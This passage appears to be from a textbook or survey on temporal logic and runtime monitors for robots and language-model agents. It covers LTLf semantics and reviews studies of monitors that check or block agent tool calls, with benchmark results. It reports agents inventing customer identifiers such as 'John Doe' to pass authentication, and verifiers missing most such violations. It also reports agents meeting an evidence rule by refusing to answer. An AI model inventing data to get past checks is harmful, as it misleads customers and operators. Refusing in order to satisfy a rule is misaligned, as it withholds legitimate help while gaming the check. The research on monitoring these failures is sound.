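The last formula fails after step 4 only because the log ends while the robot is at the shelf, so there is no next position. "Weak next", which is true at the last position, would avoid this.

LTLf is the right choice when the task has an end. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, argue that an agent works on any one task for a finite time, although nobody may know in advance how long. They give the agent a "stop" action and evaluate the formula on the trace up to that point. If a robot must deliver one parcel and finish at the dock, the LTLf formula is F delivered ∧ F G dock, because F G dock is true when the robot is at the dock at the last step of the trace. LTLf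 also suits an agent that answers a customer's request and then closes the conversation.

LTLf treats a finite trace as the complete run, so it does not suit an agent that is still running. Amjad and colleagues object to using it for monitoring because the behaviour is still infinite and only the observation is finite. If an owner evaluated G F shelf in LTLf every minute, the verdict would switch between true and false depending on whether the robot was at the shelf at that moment.

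### Strategies that never stop

Many tools that synthesise an agent from an LTLf formula produce strategies that run forever, which raises a related problem. The usual convention is that an infinite run satisfies an LTLf formula if at least one of its finite beginnings does. This suits "deliver the parcel" but gives odd results for safety properties. The robot that starts at (A, 1, out) strands itself at the shelf one step later, yet its run satisfies G (empty → dock) under this convention because the beginning that consists only of step 0 does.

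Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* that this convention also makes checking harder. Model checking against LTLf is PSPACE-complete for strategies that terminate, as it is for ordinary LTL, but EXPSPACE-complete for strategies that run forever.

The difference comes from what counts as a counterexample. A terminating strategy fails if one finite run satisfies ¬φ, and a nondeterministic automaton with exponentially many states can recognise such a run by guessing one accepting path. A non-terminating strategy fails only if every finite beginning of some run satisfies ¬φ. Different beginnings may need different accepting paths, so the automaton has to track sets of states, and there are exponentially more sets than states. Bansal and colleagues proved that some formulas need automata of doubly exponential size, and recommended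 that synthesis tools generate terminating strategies.

Zhu and De Giacomo use the opposite convention for safety properties, requiring every beginning of a run to satisfy the formula. Any safety property that LTL can express can be written as an LTLf formula in this way.

### Checking the traces of language-model agents

A monitor for a language-model agent must first turn text into labels. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to label the events and formula progression to check their order. In its experiments, even small labelling models combined with LTL matched or beat much larger models that judged the whole log. The judges' accuracy fell when related events were further apart and when there were more rules. The combined method avoids errors in checking the order of events, but a wrong label can still cause a wrong verdict, including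 one that the monitor treats as final.

SENTINEL, by Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, checks household agents in simulators at three levels. It compares the agent's translation of an English safety rule into LTL with a reference formula, checks the agent's plan against LTL rules, and then merges several simulated runs into a tree and checks that against CTL formulas. These are percentages for three of the language models tested:

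| Language model | Translation equivalent to the reference | Plan safe | Simulated execution safe | Execution safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 34.9 | 15.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the safest plans of the three models but the least safe executions. The plans and the executions came from different sets of tasks, so execution alone doesn't explain the drop in safety. But some hazards, such as a phone that ends up next to water, depend on physical details that a plan doesn't contain.

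Zhan and colleagues give three reasons for not checking the full state space. Realistic physical and visual environments have exponentially many states, nobody has a manageable symbolic encoding for continuous camera input, and probabilistic model checkers would need transition probabilities for the language model's outputs. They acknowledge that sampled runs give no formal guarantee. Only some verdicts on a sampled tree carry over to the full one. If AG safe fails on the sampled tree, the agent can reach an unsafe state, but if it holds, an unsafe branch may be missing from the sample. If EF goal holds on the sampled tree, the agent can reach the goal, but if it fails, a branch that reaches the goal may be missing. Either verdict on AG EF goal can be wrong.

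Other tools check each action before the agent carries it out. In LogicGuard, by Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, one language model chooses actions and a second one studies completed runs and proposes LTL rules for the future. A typical rule in the game Minecraft is

G (has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe),

which stops the agent from making a tool it already owns. Every learned rule has this form, so a violation is always visible at the proposed action. On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised task completion by 25 per cent over the same kind of planner without it. The learned rules are advice about efficiency more than guarantees, since the system drops a rule that blocks the agent too often. Experts write the safety rules separately.

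*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls while the language model is still writing them. Developers write rules such as "before reading an order, look up the user, and make sure that the order belongs to that user". A constraint solver decides whether the proposed call, added to the trace so far, would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the language model generate a different call. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, compliance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed without breaking the policy also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.

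*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also checks the trace before each tool call, but allows rules that no unfinished trace can violate, such as G (search → F cite), "the agent cites something after every search". It evaluates these rules on the finite trace when the run ends. In one setting, it blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This raised the average compliance score for five of seven language models, for example from 0.789 to 0.961 for Gemma-4-31B, and lowered it slightly for the other two. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule worked less well, and for three models it gave a lower score than no enforcement.

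One of AgentLTL's rules requires every name and number in an answer to have appeared in some tool's output. An agent that refuses to answer satisfies this rule, because a refusal contains no names or numbers. When Elkoussy and Perez told agents to answer only from retrieved evidence, the share of answers that obeyed the rule rose, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals.

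### What many clean runs show

One clean run is weak evidence about the next, but many clean runs are evidence that violations are rare. Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times and no run violates the requirement. If each run independently had probability p of a violation, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 0.01, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. An agent with a violation rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can put the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

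In general, n clean runs give an upper bound of about 3/n. Thirty clean runs only show that the rate is below about 10 per cent, and a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs violates the requirement, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. If the tester checks ten requirements on the same 300 runs and finds no violations, the bound stays the same, because the event "at least one of the ten is violated" also never occurred. But a company that tests 20 agents on 300 runs each should expect about one of them to pass even if every agent has a violation rate of 1 per cent.

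The bound applies only to runs of the length tested. Suppose a pallet strands the robot on one trip in a thousand. In 300 test runs of one trip each, the tester will probably see no failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. But in continuous operation, the robot is more likely than not to be stranded within 693 trips.

Like a model learned from logs, the bound applies only while the conditions stay the same. Counting violations is also uninformative for G F shelf, which requires the robot to keep returning to the shelf forever, because no finite run can satisfy or violate it. Even a robot that never leaves the dock would have "no violations in 300 runs". A finite run can violate a requirement with a deadline, such as "the robot visits the shelf at least once every 20 steps", so the count is then meaningful.

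### Blocking steps and completing tasks

A monitor that blocks unsafe actions protects a safety property, but the owner also wants the task done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured both on τ-bench with two fairly small language models. In one version of the agent, the same language model also acted as a verifier that knew the company's policy and could reject each proposed action. For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, verifiers intercepted 94.1 per cent of non-compliant proposals. Yet the agents rarely completed a task both correctly and without a violation. The table gives percentages of all attempts:

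| Language model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Completion rates hardly changed, so this result does not show that blocking ruins the task. Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier. The verifier did little to raise it and at least doubled the number of tokens used.

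The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one case without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted this as authentication. The study counted invented identifiers in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail attempts, or about 970 of 1,035. Only 345 of the 1,035 ran without a verifier, so invented identifiers got past a verifier in at least 620 attempts. If these were the 6 per cent of violations that the verifiers missed, the verifiers must have rejected about 10,000 others. But the whole study recorded only about 2,400 series of rejections, nearly all of which contained a single rejection. The interception rate therefore seems to leave out most invented identifiers.

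Checking each step separately easily misses this violation, because the policy requires looking up customers by name and postcode. The call is wrong only because the customer never gave that name, and detecting this requires the session's history. Sah and colleagues propose that a program reject every identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session. This is a safety property of the trace, so a monitor can enforce it.

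Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study. Agent-C did much better on the same benchmark, but it used stronger language models, a constraint solver instead of a prompted verifier, and a different set of rules. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences led to the better results.

A monitor can check each step perfectly and still leave a task unfinished. Suppose it blocks any drive that would immediately leave the robot with an empty battery away from the dock. From (A, 2, out), it allows the drive to the shelf, where the robot arrives with 1 unit of charge. Driving back to the aisle would use that unit, so the monitor blocks the drive at this and every later step. The robot can then never return to the dock, even though it never violates G (empty → dock). The governor described earlier prevents this by letting the robot drive on to the shelf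 only with a charge of at least 3.

Zhu and De Giacomo generalise this idea. Their algorithm computes the set of situations from which the agent can still complete its task whatever the environment does, and keeps the agent inside that set. It can also keep a second task possible, such as recharging, while the agent cleans a series of rooms. The algorithm needs a model of the environment, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that follow a written manual. The monitor derives strategies from the manual's temporal requirements, blocks calls that break the rules, and advises the language model on how to make progress. This improved both compliance and task performance in tests with several models.
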